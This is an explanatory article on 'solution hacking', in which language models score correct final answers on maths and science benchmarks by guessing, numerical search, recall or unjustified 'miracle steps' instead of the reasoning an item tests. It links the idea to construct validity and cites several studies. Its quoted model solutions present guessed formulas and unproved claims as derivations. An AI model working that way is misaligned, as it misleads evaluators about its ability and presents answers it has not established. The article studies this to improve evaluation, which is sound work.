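# Solution hacking: correct answers that skip the reasoning a problem is meant to test

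## What a test question measures and what its score shows

In solution hacking, a large language model (a system trained to produce text, like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude) gets a test problem right without doing the reasoning that the problem's author wanted to test. At the step that calls for a derivation, the model instead searches for a number that fits, recalls an answer, guesses, or just asserts the result. This matters to anyone who uses test scores to judge how well a model reasons, because most hard tests in mathematics and science grade only the final answer.

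Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems. One problem together with its reference answer makes an item, usually written (q, a*), where q is the problem and a* the reference answer. Given q, the model writes a solution s, often a page of working, and the grader pulls out its last answer, â(s). The score for the item is

score = 1 if â(s) ≡ a*, and 0 otherwise,

where ≡ means that the two count as the same answer. The rule for "the same" varies. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, accept a number that lies within 5% of the reference and a formula that is algebraically equivalent to it, so x(x + 1) passes where the reference is x² + x. Nothing before the last answer affects the score. This is final-answer grading, and its appeal is practical: a program can do it in an instant, whereas checking a page of research-level chemistry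 takes a chemist.

A model's accuracy is its average score over all items. People usually infer from "the model answered 80% of these physics problems correctly" that "the model can reason about physics". John Pavlus, in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), describes reasoning as reaching a sound conclusion through intermediate steps that follow logically from one another. Final-answer grading checks the conclusion but not the steps, so it doesn't test whether the model reasoned in this sense.

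### One equation, three paths

A test author might use the item "Solve x² − 7x + 12 = 0", with the reference answer 3 and 4, to find out whether the solver can handle quadratic equations algebraically. Ren and colleagues also use a quadratic as an example, to compare three solutions.

One solver applies the quadratic formula. The quantity under the square root is 7² − 4·12 = 49 − 48 = 1, so x = (7 ± 1)/2, and the roots are 4 and 3. The formula gives every root, so the solver also knows there are no others.

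Another solver applies the same formula but makes a sign error and writes x = (−7 ± 1)/2, which gives −3 and −4. The method is right, but that error makes the answer wrong.

A third solver substitutes whole numbers into the left-hand side. Substituting 1 gives 6, 2 gives 2, and both 3 and 4 give 0. The solver writes down "3 and 4" and stops.

The scores are 1, 0 and 1. Final-answer grading catches the sign error, but it gives the formula and the trial of whole numbers the same mark. It also ranks the third solver above the second, although the second showed more of the algebra that the item's author was after. (Whether trying candidates is a fair method here depends on what the author meant to test. A quadratic has at most two roots, so the third solver has in fact found them all.)

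The difference shows up when the equation has 11 in place of 12. The formula still works and gives x = (7 ± √5)/2, roughly 4.62 and 2.38. Trying 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 gives 5, 1, −1, −1 and 1, and no whole number gives 0. Someone who had seen only the two perfect scores on the first equation would have expected both solvers to solve the second.

### Construct validity

Psychologists and educational testers met this problem long before language models existed. They call the ability that a test claims to measure its construct. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading the score as a measure of that ability. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), which became a standard statement of the idea, Messick argued that validity is a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the test itself. On that view, a benchmark result can be good evidence that a model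 usually answers questions like these correctly, but weak evidence for the stronger claim that it can derive the answers.

Messick named two broad threats. A test may leave out part of the ability, or its scores may reflect things unrelated to the ability, which he called construct-irrelevant variance. One form of this variance is construct-irrelevant difficulty, as when a history exam in needlessly difficult prose underrates people who know their history but read poorly. Another is construct-irrelevant easiness, where clues in the format or familiarity with the particular material let some people answer correctly in a way that bypasses the ability. Messick called the resulting scores "invalidly high". His examples include a reading-comprehension passage that some candidates already know well and a sight-reading test in music where the performer has practised the piece.

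The third solver's full mark on the quadratic looks like the same thing if the construct is algebra. Messick warned that people will dispute what counts as irrelevant. For instance, skill in communicating mathematical ideas might contaminate a test of mathematical knowledge, but it was an accepted part of the broader "mathematical power" that American mathematics teachers had set as a goal. The same dispute also arises with models. If the construct is "finds the right answer by whatever means", then trying numbers, as the third solver did, is not contamination.

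Researchers have studied how test-takers exploit a test's format under the name of test-wiseness. *The Relationships between Test-Wiseness*, a study of English listening tests, traces the concept to Thorndike in 1951 and takes its definition from Millman, Bishop and Ebel (1965): the capacity to use the features of a test, or of the test-taking situation, to get a high score. *Assessing the Test-Wiseness of health science students* (1985) describes two 24-item multiple-choice forms, with four items for each of six cues, such as the length of the correct option or a question that gives away the answer to another. Thirty-nine entering medical students averaged 64.1% on one form and 65.7% on the other, and their scores on the two forms correlated at 0.68. Reading the cues was thus a fairly stable skill on which students differed, at least in this small group. A quadratic has no answer options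 to read for cues, but anyone can check an answer to it by substitution, which makes searching for one worthwhile.

### How test-takers reach their answers

The obvious remedy is to study what people do while they answer, which testers call gathering evidence from response processes. Messick held that even if a panel of experts agrees that an item looks like a test of reasoning, someone still has to show that test-takers engage in that reasoning. He listed several ways to do this, including asking people to think aloud, recording their eye movements, timing the separate parts of a task, and modelling the process on a computer.

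The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the main professional guidance for testing in the United States, contains the same requirement. The American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education publish it jointly. Padilla and Benítez (2014), in *Validity evidence based on response processes*, credit the previous edition, from 1999, as the first to treat response processes explicitly as a source of validity evidence. Zumbo, Maddox and Care note that the current edition, from 2014, keeps process data among its five sources of that evidence.

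Two passages of the 1999 text, as Padilla and Benítez quote it, fit benchmarks closely. One, about bias, warns of items that people can solve "in ways that were not intended". The other, Standard 1.8, says that if the case for using a test depends on a premise about test takers' mental operations, the test's backers should provide theory or evidence for that premise. A benchmark that its makers present as a test of reasoning depends on such a premise.

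Testers often don't examine response processes, meaning how people arrive at their answers. Padilla and Benítez cite a 2007 review by Cizek, Rosenberg and Koons in which only 1.8% of validity papers did so, and they found 63 relevant papers in their own search of the literature since 1999. The work can be simple. To find out whether scores on a Massachusetts test of adults' mathematics and reading reflected proficiency, Sireci and colleagues listed the rival explanations (people were guessing without reading, were not trying, or had run out of time), checked them against response times, and could reject them.

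A language model's written solution is already a partial record of how it worked on the problem, something like a think-aloud protocol from a person. Like a human protocol, it may be incomplete or a poor guide to the reasoning behind the answer, but graders who check only the final answer don't use it at all.

### Elimination in figure-matrix tests

Psychologists who study intelligence have been able to compare two routes to the same correct answer on figural matrices. A figural matrix is a three-by-three grid of geometric patterns with the last cell empty. The patterns follow rules. For example, an arrow may turn 90 degrees from one cell to the next, or the circles in the first two cells of a row may add up in the third. The test-taker normally picks the missing pattern from a list of options.

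There are two ways to choose the pattern that completes a grid. In constructive matching, people work out the rules, picture the missing pattern and look for it among the options. In response elimination, they compare the options with the grid, reject those with a visible error and choose among the rest. Elimination takes less effort because one wrong element is enough to reject an option, and people don't need to use all the rules.

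Arendasy and Sommer (2013), in *Reducing response elimination strategies enhances the construct validity of figural matrices*, ran two studies of response elimination. In the first, with 418 participants, the test was a weaker measure of fluid intelligence, the general ability to reason through unfamiliar problems, when people used elimination. They tended to fall back on it when an item demanded more than they could handle. In the second study, with 1,890 participants, Arendasy and Sommer redesigned the wrong options to make elimination less effective, and construct validity improved.

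Becker, Schmitz and colleagues (2016), in *Preventing Response Elimination Strategies Improves the Convergent Validity of Figural Matrices*, went further and removed the answer options for some students. They randomly assigned 151 university students to one of three versions of a 38-item test, all with the same grids. One group had to build the missing pattern by clicking on symbols from a set of 24. The other two chose from a list, in which the wrong options either broke one of the grid's rules or merely resembled the right answer.

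| Answer format | Average share of students solving an item | Correlation with intelligence test | Correlation with working memory | Correlation of number of rules with share solving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build the pattern | 44% | 0.61 | 0.54 | −0.49 |
| Choose; wrong options break a rule | 54% | 0.12 | 0.25 | −0.35 |
| Choose; wrong options look similar | 58% | 0.53 | 0.35 | −0.15 |

Test takers scored higher when the right answer was on the screen, and much higher on some items. On one grid with four rules, 7% of those who had to build the answer got it right, compared with 62% of those who chose among similar-looking patterns. More rules should make a grid harder, since finding the rules is the reasoning under test. The last column shows that this relation almost disappeared when people chose among similar-looking options, though the difference in the relation between this format and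 the building format just missed the usual threshold of significance.

These results only partly support Arendasy and Sommer. The building format correlated best with intelligence, as their account predicts, but its lead over the lookalike options (0.61 against 0.53) could easily be due to chance. The rule-breaking options, which Becker and colleagues based on Arendasy and Sommer's own categories, had the weakest correlation. Only 96 of the students, spread over three groups, took the intelligence test, so the individual correlations are imprecise. The safer conclusion is that answer format alone can change both how high people score and what the score measures.

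Becker and colleagues also had separate measures of the ability in question, so they could check whether a format weakened the link between the matrix score and an intelligence test. Most studies of language models lack such measures, so their evidence has to come from the solutions themselves.

### The problem sets and the origin of the term

Ren and colleagues gathered that evidence on three groups of problems, sorted by source. The easy group consists of textbook-style problems from SciBench, a set of college-level science problems, and from the two lowest difficulty levels of MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. The middle group consists of contest and olympiad problems from IMO-Bench, PHYBench and ScienceOlympiad. The hard group comes from the mathematics, physics and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a benchmark that Phan, Gatti and colleagues released in 2025.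 Specialists in many academic fields wrote HLE's questions to be at the limit of what models could then do.

Accuracy on the easy group was 89.1%. On the contest and HLE problems taken together, the best of the eleven models they compared, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, reached 48.1%. (That figure pools two kinds of problem, so it is not an HLE score.)

The name "solution hacking" comes from the same preprint, which six researchers at Alibaba Group and its research arm, DAMO Academy, posted in August 2026. As far as is known, it has not been peer reviewed. Alibaba also develops the Qwen models, including one of the eleven. Earlier work on mathematical proofs had already listed trial and error and "proof by example" among the fallacies that models commit. The paper on OlymMATH, an olympiad-level benchmark, had also described models guessing their way to answers, but did not estimate how often this happened.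 Ren and colleagues named the behaviour, defined it formally and tried to measure how often it occurs.

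## The definition of solution hacking

To estimate how often models hack, Ren and colleagues needed a rule that separates a hacked solution from one that is merely unusual. Their Definition 1 starts from the item (q, a*) and adds two things that most benchmarks don't record. C(q) is the targeted capability, the reasoning ability that problem q is there to test. M(q) is the set of accepted strategies, which covers every method that experts would accept as a legitimate way of using that ability. In these symbols, a solution s is a solution hack if

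- â(s) ≡ a*, and
- at an essential step, where q calls for C(q), s relies on a shortcut outside M(q) instead.

The first condition is simply that the final answer is correct, so a guess that misses is not a solution hack in this sense. (Ren and colleagues' audits look for the shortcut whatever the answer, so their hack ratio also includes wrong answers.)

The second condition concerns the targeted step, and skipping one such step is enough to meet it. A solution that proves the easy cases of an inequality and then assumes that "the key inequality holds for general n" meets the condition even if the rest of the working is sound. Admitting the gap doesn't change this, because the definition doesn't depend on intent or honesty.

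For the quadratic x² − 7x + 12 = 0 from the opening example, C(q) is the ability to handle quadratics algebraically. M(q) contains the quadratic formula, factoring into (x − 3)(x − 4), and completing the square. The reference solution is one member of M(q), so a method isn't a hack just because the item's author didn't think of it.

Suppose an item asks for the smallest value of x + 9/x when x is positive, and the reference solution uses calculus. It sets the derivative 1 − 9/x² to zero, gets x = 3, and confirms that the value there, 6, is a minimum. A solver who has never studied calculus could instead notice that

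x + 9/x − 6 = (x − 3)²/x.

The right-hand side is never negative and equals 0 at x = 3, which proves that the minimum is 6. A solver who tries x = 1, 2, 3 and 4, gets 10, 6.5, 6 and 6.25, and answers 6 has the correct answer but no proof.

The algebraic proof belongs to M(q) if the item tests whether someone can find and justify a minimum. If the item tests differentiation specifically, a strict examiner might exclude the proof. M(q) therefore depends on how broadly one describes C(q). Benchmark items seldom include such a description, so the people or models that audit a solution have to infer it from the problem. Ren and colleagues have their judges assume by default that the expected method is a principled derivation of the kind an expert in the field would give. That default suits most olympiad problems, but it would be wrong for a question about a historical date, which tests recall.

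### Three tests for a hack

Three questions make the definition easier to apply. A solution is a hack only if the answer to each of them counts against it.

T1 concerns whether the shortcut replaces an essential step. Suppose this problem is meant to test whether the solver can turn a description into an equation: "A box has a square base, is 1 metre taller than it is wide, and holds 12 cubic metres. How wide is it?" The solver writes x²(x + 1) = 12, tries x = 2, sees that 4 × 3 = 12, and stops. Trying numbers is not a way of setting up equations, and finding that 2 fits doesn't by itself rule out another width. (No other width works, because x²(x + 1) keeps growing as the width grows.) But this is not a hack, because the solver had already done the essential step of writing the equation.

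T2 concerns whether the shortcut replaces the targeted capability or exercises it. For example, a solver might have to find the next number in 2, 6, 12, 20, 30. The solver sees 1 × 2, 2 × 3, 3 × 4 and so on, and answers 42. The essential step is a guess, and no reasoning could establish the answer, because infinitely many other rules also produce those five numbers. The guess is still not a hack, because the item tests the ability to spot a plausible rule. The same guess would count against a solver who had to prove a formula.

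T3 concerns whether the reasoning proves the answer or only shows that a candidate fits some of the constraints. Suppose the solver who tried whole numbers in the quadratic had added, "A quadratic has at most two roots, so these are all of them." The solution would still use substitution instead of algebra at the essential step, and it would still not exercise algebraic technique. But it would now prove its answer, so it would not count as solution hacking under T3.

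This last verdict is debatable. One of the instructions Ren and colleagues wrote to discourage hacking allows systematic search only where search is the intended method and no analytic path exists, and even then the model must show that the search is complete. By that standard, a solution with the extra sentence still fails if the problem's author wanted algebra. T3 rewards proof, whereas the instruction also requires the particular skill being tested. Which standard should apply depends on whether experts would include a complete search in M(q) for that item.

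### A guessed formula for a self-referential sequence

All three tests apply to a mathematical case from the appendix of Ren and colleagues' preprint. The item asks for a closed form of a self-referential sequence, meaning a formula that gives the nth term directly for a sequence whose rule refers to its own earlier terms. The model lists 1, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9 and remarks that this looks like a Beatty sequence. Such a sequence takes the multiples of a fixed irrational number α and rounds each one down to a whole number:

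aₙ = floor(nα).

The model estimates from a₁₀ = 16 that α is about 1.6. The golden ratio, φ = (1 + √5)/2 ≈ 1.618, would fit, so the model chooses floor(nφ).

The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a public catalogue, lists the numbers this formula produces as the *Lower Wythoff sequence (a Beatty sequence)*. They begin 1, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9, 11, 12, 14, 16. The entry also gives a self-referential rule: start at 1, and to get from aₙ to aₙ₊₁, add 2 if n is already in the sequence and 1 otherwise. So a₂ = 1 + 2 = 3, because 1 is in the sequence, and a₃ = 3 + 1 = 4, because 2 is not. The model's guess is right for this rule.

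The terms the model quoted are much weaker evidence for φ than they seem. If floor(nα) = aₙ, then aₙ ≤ nα < aₙ + 1, so each term only confines α to the range aₙ/n ≤ α < (aₙ + 1)/n.

| n | aₙ | α is at least | α is less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.333 | 1.667 |
| 4 | 6 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| 5 | 8 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 9 | 1.5 | 1.667 |
| 10 | 16 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

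Every α from 1.6 up to, but not including, 5/3 satisfies all seven rows. The golden ratio lies in that range, but so does 1.63, which reproduces every term that the model quoted and first differs from the φ sequence at n = 8, where 8 × 1.63 = 13.04 rounds down to 13 and 8φ ≈ 12.94 rounds down to 12. Even the model's rough estimate of 1.6 matches the first twelve terms of the true sequence, failing only at n = 13, where it gives 20 instead of 21.

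More terms would narrow the range but never reduce it to a single value. If a₈ = 12, α must be below 13/8 = 1.625, and if a₁₃ = 21, it must be at least 21/13 ≈ 1.615. But φ is irrational, so nφ is never a whole number and φ always lies strictly inside the range that a term allows. Any finite number of terms therefore leaves an interval around φ, and every number in it fits those terms equally well.

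φ was a reasonable guess for the model to make, because it is the famous constant in that range and often appears in sequences of this kind. But a closely related rule shows how the guess could have failed. *On Cloitre's hiccup sequences* (Fokkink and Joshi, 2025) discusses the sequence 1, 5, 7, 9, 11, 15, 17, 21, in which the step is 4 if the previous index is already in the sequence and 2 otherwise. No formula of the form floor(nα) can produce this sequence, although its long-run slope of 1 + √3 makes it look like a candidate for one. The steps of such a formula never differ from one another by more than 1, and these steps are 2 and 4.

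### The derivation that the model skipped

A solver can find φ from the rule without guessing. Suppose that aₙ grows roughly like rn for some r. Then about one whole number in every r belongs to the sequence. Each step adds 1, plus another 1 whenever n is in the sequence, so the average step is

r = 1 + 1/r.

Multiplying by r gives r² − r − 1 = 0, whose positive root is φ.

This argument takes for granted that the sequence grows at a steady rate. Cloitre (2025), in *A study of a family of self-referential sequences*, proves that it does for a neighbouring family, where the rule checks the index of the new term and not of the one before. His sequences add y when the index is already in the sequence and z when it isn't, with y greater than z. He lets R be the highest rate to which aₙ/n keeps returning and r the lowest, and shows that

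R = z + (y − z)/r and r = z + (y − z)/R.

Multiplying the left-hand equation by r and the other by R gives two expressions for Rr. Setting them equal gives zr + (y − z) = zR + (y − z), so R = r. The growth rate therefore exists, and it solves r² − zr − (y − z) = 0. With y = 2 and z = 1, this is again the equation for φ.

The growth rate does not determine the formula, since floor(nφ) and floor(nφ + 0.3) grow equally fast but differ in some terms. The remaining step is to show that floor(nφ) obeys the rule for every n, which takes only a few lines.

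Write bₙ for floor(nφ). Then b₁ = 1, and because φ lies between 1 and 2, each step from bₙ to bₙ₊₁ is either 1 or 2. A number n is in the sequence if some whole number k satisfies n < kφ < n + 1. Dividing by φ turns this into the condition that a whole number lies between n/φ and (n + 1)/φ, or in other words that

floor((n + 1)/φ) − floor(n/φ) = 1.

The golden ratio satisfies 1/φ = φ − 1, so n/φ = nφ − n and floor(n/φ) = bₙ − n. Substituting this turns the left-hand side into bₙ₊₁ − bₙ − 1, which equals 1 exactly when the step bₙ₊₁ − bₙ is 2. So the step is 2 when n is in the sequence and 1 when it isn't, which is the rule. Since the rule and the starting value fix every later term, bₙ is the sequence.

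Fokkink and Joshi reach the same answer by a different method, using strings of 0s and 1s. They start with 1 and repeatedly replace every 1 with 10 and every 0 with 1. This produces 10, 101, 10110, 10110101 and so on, with 1s at positions 1, 3, 4, 6, 8 and onward. Every replacement block contains a single 1, at its start, so the distance from the nth 1 to the next is the length of the block that replaced digit n, which is 2 if that digit is 1 and 1 if it is 0. This is the same self-referential rule, and Fokkink and Joshi identify the resulting sequence of positions as the lower Wythoff sequence. A solver who completed either argument would have used a method in M(q), although the two arguments have little in common.

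The model did neither, and its solution is a hack under T1, T2 and T3. Under T1, it skipped deriving the formula from the rule, which is the essential step in an item that asks for a closed form. Under T2, recognising a familiar-looking list doesn't exercise the ability to derive a formula from a recursion, though it would have been acceptable if the item had only asked for a conjecture. Under T3, the model's checks show that φ fits a few terms but don't rule out any other α in the range.

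The fault was checking the guessed formula on only a few terms instead of proving it for every n, not guessing first. The proof above also begins with a candidate formula, and Cloitre proves formulas for some of his sequences in the same order, writing one down and then showing that it obeys the rule. Mathematicians also distinguish formulas that have been tested from formulas that have been proved. Fokkink and Joshi report that Robert Israel found a formula for another sequence in this family empirically and tested it on the first hundred terms, and they describe it as an empirical finding, not a theorem. Cloitre's general result for that family confirms Israel's formula, but the hundred terms alone couldn't have proved it.

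### Kinds of shortcut

Ren and colleagues sort shortcuts into five named strategies and a category for the rest. The examples here are deliberately small, and in each one the problem's author wanted solvers to derive the answer.

| Strategy | What the solver does instead of deriving | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical search | Closes in on a value by repeated trial, bisection or Newton's method | Asked for the exact positive root of x⁴ − x² − 2 = 0, halves an interval until it reaches 1.41421 and writes √2 |
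| Enumeration | Runs through candidates by brute force | Asked for every positive whole number n such that n + 1 divides n² + 1, tests n up to 100 and answers 1 |
| Pattern guessing | Works out small cases and extends the pattern without proof | Asked for the sum of the first n odd numbers, computes 1, 4, 9, 16 and answers n² |
| Formula guessing | Assumes the form of a formula or asserts it as known, then fits or checks it | Asked for the longest round trip through points on a circle, states a "known" formula and tests it on small cases |
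| Answer guessing | Proposes a plausible answer and checks it against the conditions | Asked for the right triangle with whole-number sides and perimeter 30, remembers 5, 12, 13 and adds them up |
| Other shortcut | Anything else that replaces the targeted step | Treats a pendulum that swings widely as if it swung only slightly |

The enumeration example shows that the missing argument can be as short as one line. Since n² + 1 = (n + 1)(n − 1) + 2, if n + 1 divides n² + 1, it must also divide 2, so n = 1 is the only possibility. This argument covers every n, not only the hundred values tested.

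The round trip comes from a solution that Ren and colleagues collected. The problem had 1,038 equally spaced points. The model asserted that the maximum for 2m points is known to be 2m² − 2m + 2, checked this for 4, 6 and 8 points, and substituted m = 519 to get 537,686. It gave no argument that a longer trip is impossible, which a claim about a maximum requires.

The classes overlap. Ren and colleagues classify the self-referential sequence as pattern guessing because the model extrapolated from a short list. But the model also assumed the form floor(nα) and then looked for an α to match, which fits their description of formula guessing. Experts and model judges often put the same hack into different classes, so the labels are more useful for describing individual cases than for counting them. Under Definition 1, whether a solution is a hack depends on what it replaced, not on its class.

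### Shortcuts in physics and chemistry

The named strategies come from mathematics, where a candidate answer is often quick to check. A program or a patient solver can try thousands of numbers in an equation. Physics problems that ask for a formula and chemistry problems that ask for an unknown substance seldom allow such checks, so search is rarer there. Ren and colleagues describe two other mechanisms that recur in these subjects.

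One form of solution hacking is recall followed by a consistency check. The model remembers a formula or a substance and uses the data only to confirm it, as happened with the shape of a hanging elastic rope and the identity of a thallium salt. In another chemistry case, the model has to identify a salt that is 40.0% metal by mass, and it goes through plausible salts from memory until one matches.

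The solver could also have used the data to find candidates for the salt. If M is the mass of the metal in the formula and m the mass of everything else, then M/(M + m) = 0.4, so M is two thirds of m. In a salt with one metal ion to each carbonate ion, whose mass is 60.0, the metal must have a mass of 40.0, which points to calcium (40.1). With a sulfate ion, whose mass is 96.1, the metal's mass must be 64.0, which lies between copper (63.5) and zinc (65.4). The metal's share is 40.0% in calcium carbonate, 39.8% in copper sulfate and 40.5% in zinc sulfate. Someone who remembers calcium carbonate and checks it will find that it fits, but won't know that two other common salts come within half a percentage point. Someone who works from the equation will find those salts too and have to rule them out. Both solvers do the same calculation to check the salt, but only the second uses it to identify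 the salt.

In the other mechanism, the model silently solves a simpler problem. It drops a condition or physical feature that makes the problem hard, solves what is left correctly, and presents the result as the answer to the original question. Ren and colleagues do not name this strategy, so it falls into the residual class.

Such a substitution can still earn full credit. For small swings, the period of a pendulum of length L is 2π√(L/g), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a 1-metre pendulum, this gives 2.01 seconds. An item in which the pendulum is released from 45 degrees tests whether the solver can handle a large swing, where the formula no longer holds and the true period is 2.09 seconds. A solver who ignores the angle and answers 2.01 is almost 4% off, but the answer counts as correct under the rule that accepts any number within 5% of the reference.

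Every line of that solution follows from the small-swing formula, but the formula is for a different problem. If the pendulum had been released from 5 degrees, the error would have been about 0.05%, and using the formula would have been the standard approximation and an accepted strategy.

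## How solution hacking differs from reasoning errors and from reward hacking

The 45-degree pendulum solution relies on a false step and also skips the ability that the item tests. Many other solutions have only one of these faults. Anyone judging a solution therefore has to check separately whether any step was false, which is a reasoning error, and whether the solver reached the correct answer without using the tested ability, which is a solution hack.

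### Four solutions with the same answer

Suppose the earlier item, which asks for the exact positive root of x⁴ − x² − 2 = 0, tests whether the solver can reduce an unfamiliar equation to a quadratic. Four solvers give answers that final-answer grading accepts.

| | Solver uses the algebra | Solver doesn't use the algebra |
|---|---|---|
| No false step | Substitutes y = x² and factors correctly | Closes in on the root numerically, with correct arithmetic |
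| False steps | Makes two sign errors that cancel | Closes in on the root numerically, with an arithmetic slip |

The correct derivation substitutes y for x², which gives y² − y − 2 = 0. This factors into (y − 2)(y + 1) = 0, so y is 2 or −1. Since x² can't be negative, x² = 2 and x = √2.

The numerical solver uses bisection instead of algebra. The left-hand side is −2 at x = 1 and 10 at x = 2, so it must be zero somewhere in between. At the midpoint, 1.5, it is 0.8125, so there is a root between 1 and 1.5. At 1.25 it is about −1.12, which narrows the range to between 1.25 and 1.5. After 17 halvings the interval is less than 0.00001 wide, and the solver answers "x ≈ 1.41421".

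All those statements are true. The answer gets full marks under the 5% rule, although the item required the exact value and the final interval contains infinitely many numbers. The solution is a hack under T1, T2 and T3. Ren and colleagues use a flawless bisection as their example of a hack with no step error.

The solver with the sign errors also starts from y² − y − 2 = 0, but factors it into (y + 2)(y − 1), which multiplies out to y² + y − 2. The roots of that product are −2 and 1, but the solver misreads them as 2 and −1 and so arrives at x = √2. Both steps are wrong, but this is a reasoning error and not a hack, because the solver attempted the algebra that the item tests.

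A solution can also be a hack and contain a reasoning error. If the numerical solver miscalculates 1.5⁴ as 5.5 instead of 5.0625, the left-hand side comes out as 1.25 instead of 0.8125. Both values are positive, so the search still moves towards the right number.

The distinction affects what a score predicts. Errors cancel out only by luck, so they produce few correct answers over a long test. Bisection works on any equation where the solver can find a change of sign, so a model that relies on it will keep answering such items correctly however many the test contains.

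### Correct answers with faulty reasoning

Most earlier studies looked for faults in the reasoning without examining which ability an item tested. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, studied solutions that reach the correct answer by a flawed path. They call these solutions "false positives", a term that can also mean a detector's false alarms. Their human annotators looked for jumps in reasoning, logical errors, calculation errors and conceptual errors, and could ignore small slips that didn't affect the answer. The paper gives an example of each fault, and two of the four look like hacks.

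Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model Meta released in 2024, made the jump in reasoning on a problem from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The problem defines Sₙ as the total size of the overlaps between all pairs of equal-sized subsets of {1, 2, …, n}, and asks for a number that depends on S₂₀₂₂/S₂₀₂₁. To solve it, the model needed to show that Sₙ equals n times the number of ways to choose n − 1 things from 2n − 2. It wrote seven headed steps about deriving and simplifying a formula, but never produced one. It then gave the correct answer, 245, without support, because the steps only described a plan that it hadn't carried out.

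The logical error is closer to the boundary. The problem asks for the largest possible |a| + |b| + |c| when f(x) = ax² + bx + c stays between −1 and 1 for every x from 0 to 1. A small Qwen model assumed that f(0) = 1, f(1) = 1 and f(½) = −1, solved for the coefficients, and got 8x² − 8x + 1, which gives 17. It checked that this polynomial stays within the limits and declared 17 the maximum. Its calculations are right, but they show only that 17 is possible. The missing half takes two identities:

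a = 2f(0) + 2f(1) − 4f(½) and b = 4f(½) − 3f(0) − f(1).

Since each value of f lies between −1 and 1, |a| and |b| are each at most 8. Since c = f(0), |c| is at most 1, so the total is at most 17. If the item tests whether a solver can prove a maximum, the model bypassed that test with a good guess at the extreme case.

In the calculation error, the model had to find the whole-number part of ∛4 + ∛2 + 1. It derived this expression correctly but evaluated it as 3.31758 instead of about 3.847. The whole-number part is 3 either way. In the conceptual error, the model had to find the last digit of a tower of powers made of 24 copies of 24. It misread the notation and used a tower of four copies, but it argued that an even power of a number ending in 4 ends in 6, which works for a tower of either height. In both cases the model made a mistake but still used the ability the problem calls for.

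Correct answers with faulty reasoning include both hacks and ordinary errors. This category may also miss some hacks, because an annotator looking for invalid steps would find none in a correctly executed bisection.

The figures from *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also mix solution hacks with reasoning errors. Human experts marked the earliest faulty step, if there was one, in 3,400 solutions written by twelve Qwen and Llama models. Among solutions with correct final answers, the share with a fault rose steeply with problem difficulty, from 3.5% for grade-school problems (GSM8K) to 18.8% for MATH, and to 32.2% and 51.8% for two sets of olympiad-level problems, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Because a fault could be either a guessed formula or a sign error that cancels out, these shares are not rates of solution hacking.

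### The study of miracle steps

*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a more detailed classification of how a model can reach a correct answer through incorrect reasoning. The researchers mainly studied a small Qwen3 model, with 4 billion parameters, that they had trained with a reward for correct final answers.

Mang and colleagues took 170 questions from four problem sets (30 from AIME 2024, 50 from MATH500, 40 from AMC 2023 and 50 from OlympiadBench) and collected four solutions to each, 680 in all. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each solution with a reference solution, reported any errors, and explained how the solution could still have reached the right answer. It then condensed its reports into a draft list of fault types. Four annotators, PhD students with training in advanced mathematics, decided whether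 each solution reached a correct answer through faulty reasoning. They chose a type from the draft list or wrote "Other" with an explanation, and the researchers used those explanations to revise the list. The researchers dropped five problems, one because it depended on a diagram and four because the annotators could not judge the solutions with confidence.

The final list has six categories. The last column below shows how each is usually classified under Definition 1, since a firm classification would require knowing what each item tests.

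| Category | Example | Count | Usual verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inductive overgeneralisation | Tests n = 1, 2, 3, sees that n² + n is even, and concludes that it always is | 21 | Hack |
| Outcome irrelevance | Gets x = −5 when x is 5, but the question asks for the absolute value of x | 15 | Error |
| Neglected operational preconditions | Divides by x without checking that x isn't zero | 34 | Error |
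| Unverified assumptions | Assumes that the triangle with the largest area is equilateral, which happens to be true | 18 | Hack |
| Numerical coincidence | "Cancels" the 6s in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 | Error |
| Miracle steps | After some confused working, writes the correct x = 1003 with no justification | 21 | Hack |

On this sorting, 60 of the 131 labels are for hacks and 71 are for errors. One solution can carry several labels, so these numbers count faults, not solutions. The sorting could also change with the problem. If a problem was meant to test whether solvers notice a possible division by zero, skipping that check would be a hack rather than an error. The categories also partly reflect how Gemini classifies faults, because the annotators worked from its draft list.

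Miracle steps make up 16% of the labels, but they are the clearest case of an answer that doesn't follow from the work before it. In one example, the model sets up a wrong equation, solves it to get x = −827, and then writes the correct value, x = 73, on the next line.

One solution can also contain several faults. In one olympiad problem, the task is to find all pairs of functions f and g, from positive integers to positive integers, that satisfy a given equation for every n. The model tried f(n) = n with g(n) = n, and then f(n) = n + 1 with g(n) = n. Both failed at n = 1. It next tried f(n) = n with g(n) = 1, found that this pair works at n = 1, and declared it the only solution. It also wrote n² for f(f(n)), which is n.

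Mang and colleagues classify the sudden appearance of the right pair as a miracle step, though the model could also have reached it as its third guess from a short list of simple functions. They classify the check at n = 1 as inductive overgeneralisation and the n² as outcome irrelevance. Of these three, only the n² is merely an error. The hard part of such a problem is proving that no other pair works, and the model asserted this without proof.

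A reasoning error can run through a whole solution without making it a hack. In another of their cases, a process reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up by 2, and reflects it in the y-axis. After six rounds the point is at (−7, −1), and the question is where it started. The model sensibly tried to undo the process, but it counted each of the three movements as a full round, so it went back only two rounds instead of six. Its answer, (−7, −1), is still correct because every two rounds return a point to where it was. The model didn't notice this pattern or use it as a shortcut. It attempted the intended reasoning, made a mistake, and got the right answer only because the number of rounds was even.

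### Leading models on 32 difficult questions

To find out whether larger models have the same faults, Mang and colleagues collected 32 questions that the small model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, with faulty reasoning behind every correct answer. Four leading models of September 2025 then each answered every question once, and people checked the solutions.

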